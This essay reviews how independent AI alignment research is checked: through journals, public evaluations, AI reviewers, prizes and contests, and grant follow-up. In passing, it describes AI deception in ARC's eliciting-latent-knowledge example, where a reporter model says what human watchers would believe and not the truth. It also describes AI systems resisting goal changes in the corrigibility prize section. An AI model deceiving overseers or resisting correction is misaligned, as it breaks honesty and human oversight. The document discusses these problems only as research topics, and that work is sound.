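The Journal grew out of the ILIAD series of alignment conferences. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describe a first issue of nine workshop papers and invite submissions for a second, linked to the ODYSSEY conference in Berkeley that August. They hoped to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. They didn't have the staff to moderate comments on the proceedings' website, so they suggested that authors post links on the forums instead. Readers of the official version could then miss the discussion, and a commenter asked for links from that version to the forum threads.

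ODYSSEY offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for the reviewer abstract. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so the total with the abstract was about $850 a paper, less than a third of what the Journal's founders are now considering.

The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. Reviewers submitted their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors' replies after the conference. Payment might work better if part of it depended on taking part in the whole conversation, though the conference deadline could also explain why reviewers were quick at first. The trial had no unpaid group for comparison, and when the founders described it, they hadn't yet sent the payments or asked reviewers what they thought of them. The trial provides decent evidence that reviewers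 can write helpful abstracts, but very little about whether paying them improves reviews.

Writing a formal paper can help its author before any reviewer sees it. *research reflections* describes one ILIAD contributor's surprise that several separate ideas came together during the writing, although the contributor still thought the paper left much to be desired.

### Whose work the Journal will review

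The Journal's editors want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or an argument "precise enough to be wrong". They welcome experiments that test such claims and also want careful studies of misalignment in leading AI systems. They will normally reject benchmark papers without peer review, along with tests of what a model can do that offer no conceptual advance, and interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

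The cases from earlier sections show how much this leaves out.

| Work | Likely response | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A correct resampling theorem | Review | It is a general mathematical claim |
| Gillen and Harwood's counterexample | Review | The editors want refutations |
| Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoder features | Probably decline | They mainly report what the method found in particular models |
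| Heap and colleagues' test on random networks | Hard to predict | It undermines a widely used score, but offers little theory |
| Smith and colleagues' comparison with probes | Probably decline | It compares performance on a practical task |

The interest in negative results is one of the best parts of the plan. The editors invite counterexamples, impossibility theorems, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. The Dovetail organiser, who had three years of research and no finished result, might have had something to submit. A researcher who spends six months learning why a definition doesn't work could get a citable publication and save others from repeating the work.

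But independent researchers who train small models and study their internals mostly fall outside the Journal's scope, as do those who build tests for deception. Much of this work can go to machine learning conferences, which suit experiments better than conceptual essays. The narrow scope makes sense for eight editors who have to find qualified reviewers for everything they accept, but it also means the Journal won't solve the general problem of checking independent research. The Journal may not help much with replication either, since its managers have no plans yet to support repeats of other people's experiments.

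The review process has had little testing so far. The Journal began by inviting selected authors to submit. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. That day, the website listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total but had only three, and two papers had none. This shortage is a poor sign for a journal that hopes eventually to publish within about a month of submission, but the papers may only just have arrived.

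One of the four is a critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. It will test the editors' standards, because they say they will reject surveys "without deep synthesis". The other three present theorems or mathematical models.

### Who pays for the Journal

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the Journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed money, and NTT Research, a corporate laboratory, provided in-kind support. If John Wentworth or another Survival and Flourishing Fund grantee submits a paper, the fund will have helped pay for both the research and the review.

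The Journal's legal host is Principles of Intelligence, the parent organisation of PIBBSS, whose fellows might submit papers. MacKinlay was a research resident with PIBBSS. These ties weaken the Journal's claim to be an outside check, though they are no worse than those in the rest of the field, and learned societies have long published their own members' work in their journals. Donors might also want the research they pay for to be accepted.

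Reviewers from neighbouring disciplines who have never applied to an alignment funder would be a good protection against conflicts of interest, and the founders want to recruit them. Publishing the reviewers' names will let readers see whether the founders succeed. The editors could also state beside each paper whether it shares a funder with the Journal. When the founders set out their plans, they listed the conflict-of-interest policy as unsettled.

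### Public evaluation without a verdict

The Unjournal commissions and publishes independent evaluations of research, but does not accept or reject papers as a journal would. Readers can therefore see critical evaluations that a journal would usually send privately to the author. For a funder judging a particular piece of work, these evaluations are more useful than a list of accepted papers.

The Unjournal still has to choose what to evaluate. Its *Research candidates for evaluation* invites the public to suggest papers and rate how much each one needs an evaluation. It can hide existing scores until raters have given their own, so that they don't copy earlier opinions. The team then makes the final choice. An independent researcher whose paper isn't chosen goes without this check, much like one whose forum post nobody reads.

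The Unjournal usually evaluates research in economics, quantitative social science, forecasting and policy. It has evaluated a survey of expert opinion on AI safety practices and a forecasting tournament on existential risks, but technical alignment work is mostly outside its scope. Its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) admits that the team had no clear strategy for AI after more than a year of treating it as a priority. The team also asked whether to take on more technical safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal.

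Slow review can easily come too late. In October 2025, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in a forum post that reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding success, uses computing power very inefficiently and might be near an effective limit. He inferred this from the slopes of lines on charts from which companies had removed the axis numbers. The Unjournal thought its evaluators were well placed to check this reasoning. Six months later, nobody had done an independent audit, newer research had changed the evidence, and the team was asking whether an audit was still worthwhile. A narrow one could be, because people will keep citing the post and other researchers may copy its method.

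### AI reviewers

An independent researcher can now get a detailed review from an AI service, without asking a journal or a colleague. Refine, one of the better-regarded services, costs about $30 to $50 a paper and takes roughly half an hour. The Alignment Journal reviewed these services and found no independent, systematic comparison of them with each other or with human reviewers. Most of the praise is anecdotal, and the Journal's staff aren't sure that the services are much better than a good prompt to a leading model.

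Conferences have better evidence about AI reviews. At its 2026 conference, AAAI gave one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The reviews took less than 24 hours in total and cost under $1 a paper. The organisers then asked authors, reviewers and committee members to compare the AI reviews with the human ones, and received 5,834 responses. The table shows the average difference on a scale from −2 to +2, where a negative number means the AI reviews did worse.

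| What people rated | AI reviews compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Finding technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points nobody had considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Making technical errors of their own | −0.22 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

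These are opinions from people who chose to respond, and authors were more positive than committee members. Among reviewers, 46.6% said the AI had caught something humans would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed something humans would notice. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The most common complaint was that it judged novelty and importance poorly.

The AAAI team also planted errors in copies of 120 accepted papers and checked whether AI reviews mentioned them. On 783 altered copies, the conference's multi-stage system found about 21 more of every 100 errors than a model given one simple prompt. That is a large improvement for an author who would otherwise paste a draft into a chatbot. The test compared only two AI methods, so it can't show that either one beats a careful human. Models have also improved a great deal since the 2025 pilot, and today's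 may find more errors and nitpick less.

A different experiment used AI to improve the human reviews. At ICLR 2025, another large machine learning conference, an AI system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and sent their writers private suggestions, for example when a comment was vague or the paper had already answered it. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. Judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the new one 89% of the time. Clearer reviews should help authors, but we can't tell from this whether the conference accepted better papers.

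The Unjournal has compared AI ratings of papers with human ones. In a preliminary sample of about 33 to 45 papers, the strongest models agreed with human evaluators about as well as the humans agreed with each other, though the uncertainty is wide. If humans agree with each other only modestly, a model can match that level of agreement without being especially accurate.

AI might be more reliable at settling factual disputes than at judging whole papers. Allen-Zhu and Xu have proposed that authors and reviewers try to persuade an AI arbitrator instead of each other. They argue that following a dispute in which both sides present their case is much easier than reviewing a paper from scratch. Such an arbitrator could have helped Adam Shimi's team and Daniel Kokotajlo settle what Kokotajlo's post assumed, but it would have been less help in judging whether the post was important.

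When ICML, a third large conference, surveyed its community before its 2026 meeting, about 40% of reviewers strongly preferred a ban on language models in reviewing. About 30% strongly preferred letting reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to form judgements. ICML adopted both policies and assigned papers to reviewers accordingly. Signatories of the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose seems to come mostly from AI. They argue that such prose gives a reviewer less reason to believe that the authors chose each claim and would defend it. LessWrong labels machine-written text for a similar reason.

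The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, as long as they take responsibility for the result. Its editors may use detectors for AI-written text to decide which papers need a closer look, but not as a reason to reject them. This policy is better than LessWrong's filter for researchers who write poor English, provided the reviewers are as tolerant as the editors.

The staff also plan to try specialised AI reports on submissions, which reviewers would see only after sending in their own first reports. A reviewer may then miss a problem that the AI has already found, and have to raise it later. The delay is still worthwhile, because reviewers who all started from the same AI report would tend to repeat its mistakes, and an editor could take their agreement for independent confirmation.

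## Prizes and contests as quality control

Unlike the Alignment Journal, which pays people to read papers, prizes pay the authors. Someone still has to read the work to choose the winners, and may find mistakes in it. Organisers can set a question and invite answers, run a short research sprint, or reward work that people have already published. How closely anyone checks the work depends a lot on the format.

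### Judging by counterexample

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to answer honestly when it knows the answer. In ARC's main example, one AI system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera pointed at a diamond will show, and another, the reporter, answers questions about the diamond. The reporter should translate what the predictor knows, but it could instead work out what a person watching the video would believe and say that. If a thief hacks the camera, the predictor may know that the diamond is gone while such a reporter says it is safe. The two kinds of reporter give the same answers as long as nothing fools the people watching, so training on answers that people have marked as correct may produce either one.

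Entrants had to propose a way of training that would favour the good reporter. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then looked for a counterexample, a possible situation in which the proposed training would still produce the bad reporter. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a proposal that survived every counterexample ARC had already described.

Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A bad reporter gives the answer "safe" both when the diamond is there and when a hacked camera only makes it look that way, so its answers vary less than those of a good reporter, which distinguishes the two cases. But a bad reporter could also vary its answers by picking at random among the stories that fit the video. ARC had already listed that counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only an honourable mention.

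Sam Marks won $20,000 for a proposal that was harder to refute. A thief might put a false picture in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the switch happens between two frames. The good reporter would give almost the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the bad reporter would change from "stolen" to "safe" on the tenth, because a person watching would no longer notice anything. Training could therefore penalise reporters that change their answers a lot when the predictor's internal state has changed only a little. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so a good reporter would have to change its answer abruptly too.

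Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC's write-up groups about 90% of the proposals by strategy and explains what breaks each strategy, including the winning ones. A prize therefore meant that ARC had to work harder to refute the idea, and a funder would be wrong to conclude that the idea worked. A refuted proposal might still work in practice, because ARC was looking for a method that works in the worst case and said that the situations it described might or might not come up.

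ARC's ELK contest gave entrants unusually good feedback. They could send in a rough outline and get a short reply on whether it was likely to qualify. When ARC told one entrant that existing counterexamples already covered two outlines, the entrant posted both under *Prizes for ELK proposals* on LessWrong and asked for an explanation. After the results, another unsuccessful entrant described a method for picking out the good reporter after training, and received a clearer refutation than most forum posts ever get. A reply explained that the bad reporter has far too many variants for the method to work, and the entrant agreed that it was a dead end.

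ARC consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu at the time. If each proposal took an hour to judge, judging all 197 once would have taken one person about five working weeks. ARC admitted that its standards had been slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it didn't plan to correct. The rules also became stricter during the contest. Later entries had to survive any new counterexample ARC posted, so an idea that would have won in January could fail in February.

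According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, ARC ran the contest mostly to find people it might hire, and only partly to find good ideas. ARC recommended the problem as a way to "get into ARC's headspace". A contest like this trains entrants to think like the judges, which helps explain why sociologists who studied the field counted prize competitions among the ways it spreads its ideas. ARC was surprised by how many entrants converged on approaches it had already considered. Those entrants probably learned a lot, but familiar ideas do little to help judges find their blind spots.

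### Top prizes that nobody won

The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. In one winning task, a model has to repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake. Small models usually copy the mistake as instructed, while larger ones more often correct it.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a contest whose entries went through checks that few forum posts receive. Entrants had to supply at least 300 examples and show that larger versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 did worse on them. The organisers then tested each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants couldn't have used to select their examples. For the winning tasks, contractors also answered a sample of at least 50 questions, because marking right answers as wrong can make a model look worse. The contractors agreed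 with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time. People who entered the first of the two rounds got their results and reviewers' comments in time to improve their work for the second, and two first-round winners submitted better datasets.

The two rounds of the Inverse Scaling Prize drew 99 submissions. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each, one more than planned, but none won the $100,000 grand prize or any of the five second prizes of $20,000. The organisers paid $55,000, or 22% of the money on offer. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* explains that they awarded no grand prize because they had not found robust problems of major long-term importance.

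Other contests have also paid well below their advertised maximum. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for work on two alignment problems, but said most prizes would be $1,000 to $20,000. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, the judges received 118 submissions and gave seven main prizes, the largest being $16,000. They published comments on the winning entries.

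| Contest | Entries | Main prizes | Highest prize offered | Highest prize paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 197 | 32 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | 11 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7 | $100,000 | $16,000 |

Withholding a top prize makes the smaller ones more informative. If organisers must always name a grand winner, winning shows only that the other entries were worse. A third prize in the Inverse Scaling Prize shows that the task passed specific tests and that the judges were willing to say it wasn't a major discovery. But the organisers alone decide what counts as major, and other reviewers might well disagree. Entrants also bear the risk that no top prize is awarded, so someone who spent a month on a task because of the $100,000 prize had a much worse deal than the advertisement suggested.

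The checks also missed a problem with one winning task, which asks whether arguments like this one are valid: "If John has a pet, he has a dog. He doesn't have a dog, so he doesn't have a pet." A reader who looked at the data commented under the announcement that the correct answer always seemed to be "yes". A large model might therefore score badly because it answers "no" more readily, even if it reasons at least as well as a small one. The contractors couldn't have caught this, since every label was right.

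Another reader examined a task in which models should capitalise a sentence and ignore any commands it contains. The worked examples all began with a lower-case letter, but the test sentence began with a capital. When the reader changed that letter to lower case, one of OpenAI's models started its answer correctly with more than 99% probability.

Later tests on larger models also changed the results. On several winning tasks, Google's PaLM models got worse with size at first and then improved. One of the contest's organisers objected that the first version of this comparison had altered some of the prompts, and the researchers revised it. The prize was useful in drawing enough attention to the tasks that other people checked them, but they did so after the judges had awarded the money.

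### A weekend of research and half an hour of judging

Apart Research ran one of its weekend contests, on responding to AI incidents, from 11 to 13 September 2026 with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The contest drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight of them. Apart told judges to expect to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including written comments. At 25 minutes each, judging every entry once would take about 98 hours, which is about 30 judges' work at eight reports each. Having a second judge for every entry would double that.

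Judges give each project separate scores from 1 to 5 for potential impact, quality of the work and clarity of the write-up. Under the public scoring guide, a 3 means solid work for a weekend, and no more than about 5–10% of projects should get a 5 on any scale. Judges also write an anonymous critique for the team. Apart aims to send comments to every team, not just the winners, but can't when a judge doesn't file a review. Those comments may help a beginner without colleagues more than a small prize would.

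Half an hour is enough to notice that a report makes a claim it never tests. It is hardly enough to rerun an experiment, and the judge also has to stay consistent from one report to the next. Schipper read seven reports in one evening and the eighth the next day. He expected his standard to slip, so he prepared four safeguards before opening the first report:

- He copied Apart's scoring guide word for word, because a paraphrase would have become a second guide.
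- He asked every report the same questions and let each answer affect only one score, so that good typesetting couldn't raise the score for method.
- He took upper limits from the guide. For example, a report that didn't acknowledge its limitations couldn't get a 3 for method.
- He wrote one sentence explaining each project's score, and compared later projects with that sentence instead of his memory.

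Schipper then ran a short script that compared the first four reports with the last four. The average clarity score had risen from 2.50 to 3.25, and he concluded that his standard had dropped. The other two averages had risen by 0.50 and 0.25.

The script's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last four reports may simply have been clearer. There are 70 ways to divide those eight clarity scores into a first four and a last four, and 36 of them produce a gap of at least 0.75 in one direction or the other. A perfectly consistent judge would therefore see a gap this large about half the time from the order of the pile alone.

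Schipper's remedy was better than his statistic. He reopened the first four reports and compared each with the sentence he had written about it, rather than adjusting the scores, which he thought would replace one drift with another. Two of the sentences still seemed right, but he decided he had read the other two reports too harshly. That suggests his standard had moved, although he already knew which direction of drift the script had indicated, and rereading only the early reports couldn't show whether he had been too generous to the later ones. Organisers could learn more by giving the same few reports to several judges in different orders.

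According to Apart Research's *About*, more than 8,700 people have taken part in its sprints and submitted over 1,700 projects. Apart counts more than 60 publications, but some presumably came from its fellowships and staff, so probably fewer than 4% of sprint projects have led to one. That rate is unsurprising for work done in a weekend, but it means a sprint prize is mostly evidence that a team is promising and that someone should look at what it does next.

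### Rewarding work that already exists

Retroactive funding is money paid for work already done, once someone can judge its value. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, manages the Corrigibility Research Fund as a volunteer. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The donor Peter McCluskey provided the first money, and Lightcone Infrastructure hosts the fund and makes the final decision on every award.

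Harms gave out $27,000 in prizes in July 2026 and announced a further $48,000 in September. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) names about two dozen winners from the two rounds, in roughly a dozen teams. Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto is at the top of the list, with $14,000. Harms writes that the awards are more ad hoc than he would like, that they represent "only my single perspective", and that readers shouldn't take their sizes too seriously.

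An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because after a change it would stop pursuing the original. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows how to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version. Roughly, the system predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent changes without giving anything up, and chooses its actions by that prediction. It then gains nothing by actually working to prevent them. Harms thought that none of the past year's papers was a huge leap, but that this one was perhaps the clearest advance. ICML, the machine learning conference, also accepted the paper as a poster for its 2026 meeting, so the best-paid winner had both university backing and a paper that had passed formal review.

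A retroactive judge has an important advantage over a grantmaker, because the paper already exists and other people have had time to criticise it. Waiting also helps, since a prize for the resampling theorem in its first month would have gone to a false result. Harms plans to award at least $60,000 more in mid-December, partly for work done this year, and people will have had little time by then to criticise papers from the autumn.

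Researchers don't have to apply. Harms watches the forums and arXiv, and anyone can email him a suggestion. This saves everyone time, but people who don't win get no comments and may never know whether he read their work. He said he deliberately passed over Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, John Wentworth and several others because he preferred to spend a modest budget on people who were less established and clearly still working on the topic. The awards are therefore not meant as a ranking of the best research on corrigibility.

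Relying on one judge is risky, but Harms has reduced the risk in some sensible ways. He can't give money to himself, his family or anyone currently at MIRI. In the comments on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, he says he has set aside prize money for one of his own critics and would love to fund negative results. He was undecided when readers urged him to publish the awards, but he later published them with his reasons, so outsiders can now disagree with particular choices.

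Harms's reviews of grant applications to the same fund show how much one person's first impressions can change. *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* compares his opinions of 93 applications with those of the AI model Claude. In about 13% of cases, he disagreed with Claude about whether an application was promising, then came round to Claude's view after looking again. Claude was working from a description of Harms's criteria, and could sometimes see how he had replied to the applicant. The comparison was a useful test of whether he applied his criteria consistently, but it couldn't show whether they were good ones. A second person who disagrees with Harms about corrigibility would be a much better check on the prizes.

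### Whether anyone can live on prizes

The $75,000 averages about $3,100 each across two dozen people. The median applicant for a grant from the same fund asked for $25,000. The $60,000 planned for December would bring the year's prizes to $135,000, enough to pay for one and a half researchers at the $90,000 that Wentworth expected to make in 2021.

Contests can pay well for the time involved. ARC's $274,000 in prizes averaged about $1,400 per proposal. One entrant reported spending 20 to 30 hours, which at that average would be roughly $56 an hour, far more than LessWrong's prizes for reviews. But 141 of the 197 proposals earned nothing. Even if a researcher could enter four such contests a year, which is more than are usually held, the same odds and prizes would mean expected winnings of about $5,600 and a 49% chance of winning no main prize.

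Contests also come to an end. The AI Alignment Prize ran from 2017 to 2019, and its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to a short history on LessWrong, which lists a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time as bottlenecks. Harms hopes to make his prizes regular, predictable and large enough for researchers to plan around, but *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) warns that the fund's future isn't guaranteed. Researchers therefore can't rely on future prizes for income when deciding whether to spend a year on a proof.

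In principle, an investor could solve this by paying the researcher now in return for a share of any later prize, and Harms's fund would like to encourage this. But prizes are still too small. An investor who paid $10,000 for the whole of a future prize, and thought the researcher had a 20% chance of winning, would need the prize to be at least $50,000 to break even. With a $14,000 prize, the claim would have an expected value of $2,800.

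Prizes therefore favour people who already have an income, such as professors and staff at AI companies. Someone looking back on the AI Alignment Prize suggested paying out as soon as work is good enough, minus any salary or grants the winner had already received for it. An independent researcher living on savings would then get more than a salaried one for the same paper. The organisers would have to ask winners about their finances, which is a bit awkward, but the money would go to the people who most need it.

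The fund plans to take a more practical approach, giving a grant to start the work and a prize if it turns out well. The grant covers the researcher's living expenses, and the prize gives them a reason to finish and to write clearly. The prize also rewards researchers whose work turns out better than the grantmaker expected.

### What prizes leave undone

Prizes can replace some of the ranking that journals do, and they are good at drawing attention to a neglected problem. They also find errors when the judges look for them, as ARC did. A funder reading an application should therefore ask what the judges of a prize checked. Winning $5,000 because existing counterexamples didn't break an idea is useful evidence about the idea, while winning a weekend sprint is mostly evidence about the team.

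Not winning a prize is very weak evidence about the quality of research. ARC warned that failing to win was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value, and judges who award prizes retroactively can reward only work they notice. Independent researchers with few readers are the easiest to overlook, even though they have the most to gain from a prize.

Prizes also can't provide much supervision. ARC came closest by replying to outlines, which let entrants change course before finishing. Teams in weekend sprints get critiques after the sprint ends, and the winner of a retroactive prize may have worked for a year without feedback from anyone. In both cases, the comments come too late to improve anything but the next project.

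Correction is also a problem, because nobody has the job of rechecking winning work. The readers who found weaknesses in the Inverse Scaling tasks were volunteers. Organisers could fix part of this cheaply by setting aside 10% of each large award to pay a critic, which would be $1,400 for Hudson's prize. The critic's report should appear beside the prize announcement, so that people who hear about the work because it won will see it.

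## Following up grants: reports, check-ins and retrospective evaluation

Unlike the judge of a retroactive prize, who can read the finished work before paying for it, a grantmaker usually pays first and has to follow up to learn what the grant produced. Funders of independent alignment research follow up less than a newcomer might expect, partly because some think tracking individual grants teaches them little, and partly because they lack the time.

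### What grantees have to report

The LTFF required every grantee to send a progress report showing how they had spent the money. When a grantee applied for a renewal, managers evaluated their earlier work in detail. Otherwise managers looked back informally, mostly at grants that had been controversial or had gone unusually well or badly. Many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation, and managers had no routine forecasts to compare the results with. A researcher who never applied for another grant could probably satisfy the fund by accounting for the money.

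Conventional funders can be stricter. FFAR, an American foundation for agricultural research, requires in its *Grantee Forms and Requests* that grantees send a progress report within 30 days of the end of each year and a final report within 90 days of the end of the award. If a report is late, the foundation delays the next payment. This is a good way to get reports on time, but it stops working once the foundation has paid the whole grant.

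Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, originally expected to review each grant in depth and publish the results. Davis (2018) explains in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that the foundation makes many risky grants in the hope that a few will succeed spectacularly, and that it found closely tracking each one wasn't very informative. Staff now call grantees about every six months to ask what is working, what has gone wrong and what comes next. They record "updates", which change how much they expect from the grant, "lessons", which change how they choose grants, and "impact", which they reserve for major milestones. They expect most grants to produce no lessons. Davis points out that the failure of a project with a 50% chance of success shouldn't necessarily change anyone's mind.

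Funders can learn much more from a long run of failed grants than from one. Suppose staff give each of 20 unrelated grants a 50% chance of success, and only three succeed. If their estimates were right, a result that bad would happen only about once in 800 times, so they should suspect that they are too optimistic. They can learn this only if somebody records the predictions and the outcomes. Open Philanthropy's staff scored their original predictions when they considered a renewal. But grantees who never ask for a renewal would be missing from that record unless someone scored them separately, and their projects probably failed more often.

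Coefficient Giving still relies mainly on phone calls and direct requests for information to follow a grant's progress, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. To satisfy regulators, some grantees must also write reports for the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that pays out some of the money on Coefficient's recommendation. Coefficient typically doesn't see these reports, doesn't use them to decide on renewals and advises grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. Donors therefore can't assume that anyone has used a grantee's annual reports to judge the research.

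### When a grantee delivers nothing

Funders have clear rules for grantees who stop early. Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines* cover people it pays to study independently or change careers, among others. By default, someone who stops early must return money in proportion to the time left. In one example, a grantee with $30,000 for six months of full-time study takes a part-time job of 20 hours a week for the last two months, and can either study for an extra month or return $5,000. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* still requires grantees to report other income, and Coefficient may change the size or length of the grant in response.

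These rules concern how grantees spend their time and don't test the quality of their work. A grantee who gets an excellent job after three months would normally owe $15,000, but one who studies for all six months owes nothing, even after learning very little. This is reasonable for a grant that replaces a salary. Institutions with money for a specific project must similarly return whatever they haven't spent or committed by the end, unless they get an extension.

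Coefficient Giving has a separate channel for suspected misconduct. Anyone with concerns about its staff or grantees can report them through EthicsPoint, an independent service that protects the person's confidentiality and passes the report to staff who weren't involved. This does part of the job of a university misconduct office. Inventing data would presumably count as a violation of professional standards, but an honest failure wouldn't.

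The main penalty for honest but unsuccessful work therefore seems to be that the funder doesn't give another grant. The LTFF saved its detailed evaluations for people who wanted another grant, and at Open Philanthropy the check-in calls were central to renewal decisions. Losing a renewal is serious for a researcher with no other income, but matters little to someone who has already decided to take a job at an AI company.

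Refusing a renewal can also punish a project that is merely slow. Open Philanthropy funded a programme meant to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. The programme helped 58 in 2016, and the foundation declined to renew the grant, largely because of what it had learned about demand from American farms and problems with visas. Two of the farms then secured visas for another 59 Haitians. Davis acknowledges that the foundation may have stopped too early, or that the programme may no longer have needed its money. A theory that might take ten years to prove useful will be much harder to judge than this programme, which had a countable goal.

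A refusal works best when other funders know the reason for it. The LTFF's former grantees now have to apply to other funders, who may never have seen their progress reports. Oliver Habryka and Caleb Parikh both evaluate projects for Lightcone Commons, so some of the fund's knowledge survives, but much of it may depend on what they remember.

### Sempere's evaluation of the LTFF

The most useful public attempt to find out what LTFF grants achieved is a 2021 review by an outsider, Nuño Sempere. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* examines the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose grantees by then had about two years or more to produce something. Sempere set aside five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and judged the other 23.

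His method was deliberately quick. For each grantee, he briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, then compared what he found with the purpose of the grant. If the plan had changed, he asked whether the grantee had done something similarly valuable. He consulted few other people because consulting more would have made the project much more expensive.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Funding | Share of grants | Share of funding |
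|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | $178,500 | 26% | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | $147,250 | 22% | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | $80,000 | 13% | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | $110,000 | 13% | 14% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | $287,900 | 26% | 36% |
| All grants judged | 23 | $803,650 | 100% | 100% |

Eleven grants (48%), with 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. The success rate by number would be 48% if all six grants with very little information failed, and 74% if they all succeeded. Those six averaged about $48,000, against $30,000 for the rest, so the success rate by money could be anywhere from 41% to 76%.

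Sempere summarised the result as "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than his table suggests. He may also have been thinking of the five grants he had set aside. If those five and the six with very little information all count as failures, the success rate is 39% by number and 33% by money. But he doesn't explain the figure, and the table is the better guide.

The grants also covered much more than alignment research. One paid $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views when he got the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected but noted that its value depends on whether the videos lead to more researchers, donors or some wider change, which is hard to measure. Another grant gave $50,000 to the organiser of a community centre in Moscow. The centre's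 website was in Russian, so Sempere relied on the organiser's account that the grant had kept the centre open until it could support itself. He rated this grant as successful as expected.

The research grants to individuals seem to have gone fairly well. Sempere reported that most recipients had visible results, and that those who didn't seemed to have had vaguer plans. He admitted that he might be calling a plan vague because he knew it had failed. People who had done similar work before getting a grant did significantly better, which supports the LTFF's habit of looking at past work. It could also mean that people who can afford to work unpaid first are more likely to get funded.

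The evaluation's biggest weakness is missing information. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a grantee's silence as failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that the researchers had produced work but hadn't published it or had put it somewhere hard to find. In a quick search, someone who withheld a result because it was dangerous would look the same as someone who did nothing.

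The categories also leave out how much each success was worth. Suppose one of the 11 successful grants was worth 100 units, the other ten were worth one unit each, and the failures were worth nothing. The total would be 110 units. A more cautious fund with 20 successes worth one unit each would have a much higher success rate, 87%, but a total of only 20 units. Sempere was disappointed by his result but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A reader had the opposite first reaction, that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. The table isn't enough to determine who was right, but it is modest evidence that the fund's expectations were reasonable, because six grants beat them and six fell short.

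### Later evaluations

Sempere was surprised that neither the LTFF nor a large donor had already done a similar evaluation. His covers fewer than 3% of the 820 or so grants the fund eventually made. LTFF managers once said they were conducting retrospective evaluations, with particular attention to grants that paid people to learn new skills, and hoped to share results within months. The fund apparently closed without publishing them. Habryka said he was quite sad that such evaluations weren't being done, and that better public retrospectives would be among his top priorities if he had more time.

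The fund's managers did lack time. Asya Bergal (2023) recalls in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund made 34 grants in 2020. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it made 263. Spending an eight-hour day evaluating each one would have taken about 2,100 hours, which is what eight managers working five hours a week would work in a year. Evaluating a sample of 20 would have taken only 160 hours, so the workload better explains the lack of a complete evaluation than the lack of any evaluation.

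While Bergal was in charge, the fund also stopped requiring detailed public reports on its grants and allowed some grants to stay out of its public database. Bergal thought this let the fund make more good grants, which mattered more than adding to public knowledge. That is a fair defence for a funder, but it left donors with less evidence that the extra grants were good. In a comment on Bergal's post, Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, said she hadn't returned to the fund partly because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles "with relatively little supervision". Evaluating old grants would also have provided some supervision of the people who chose them.

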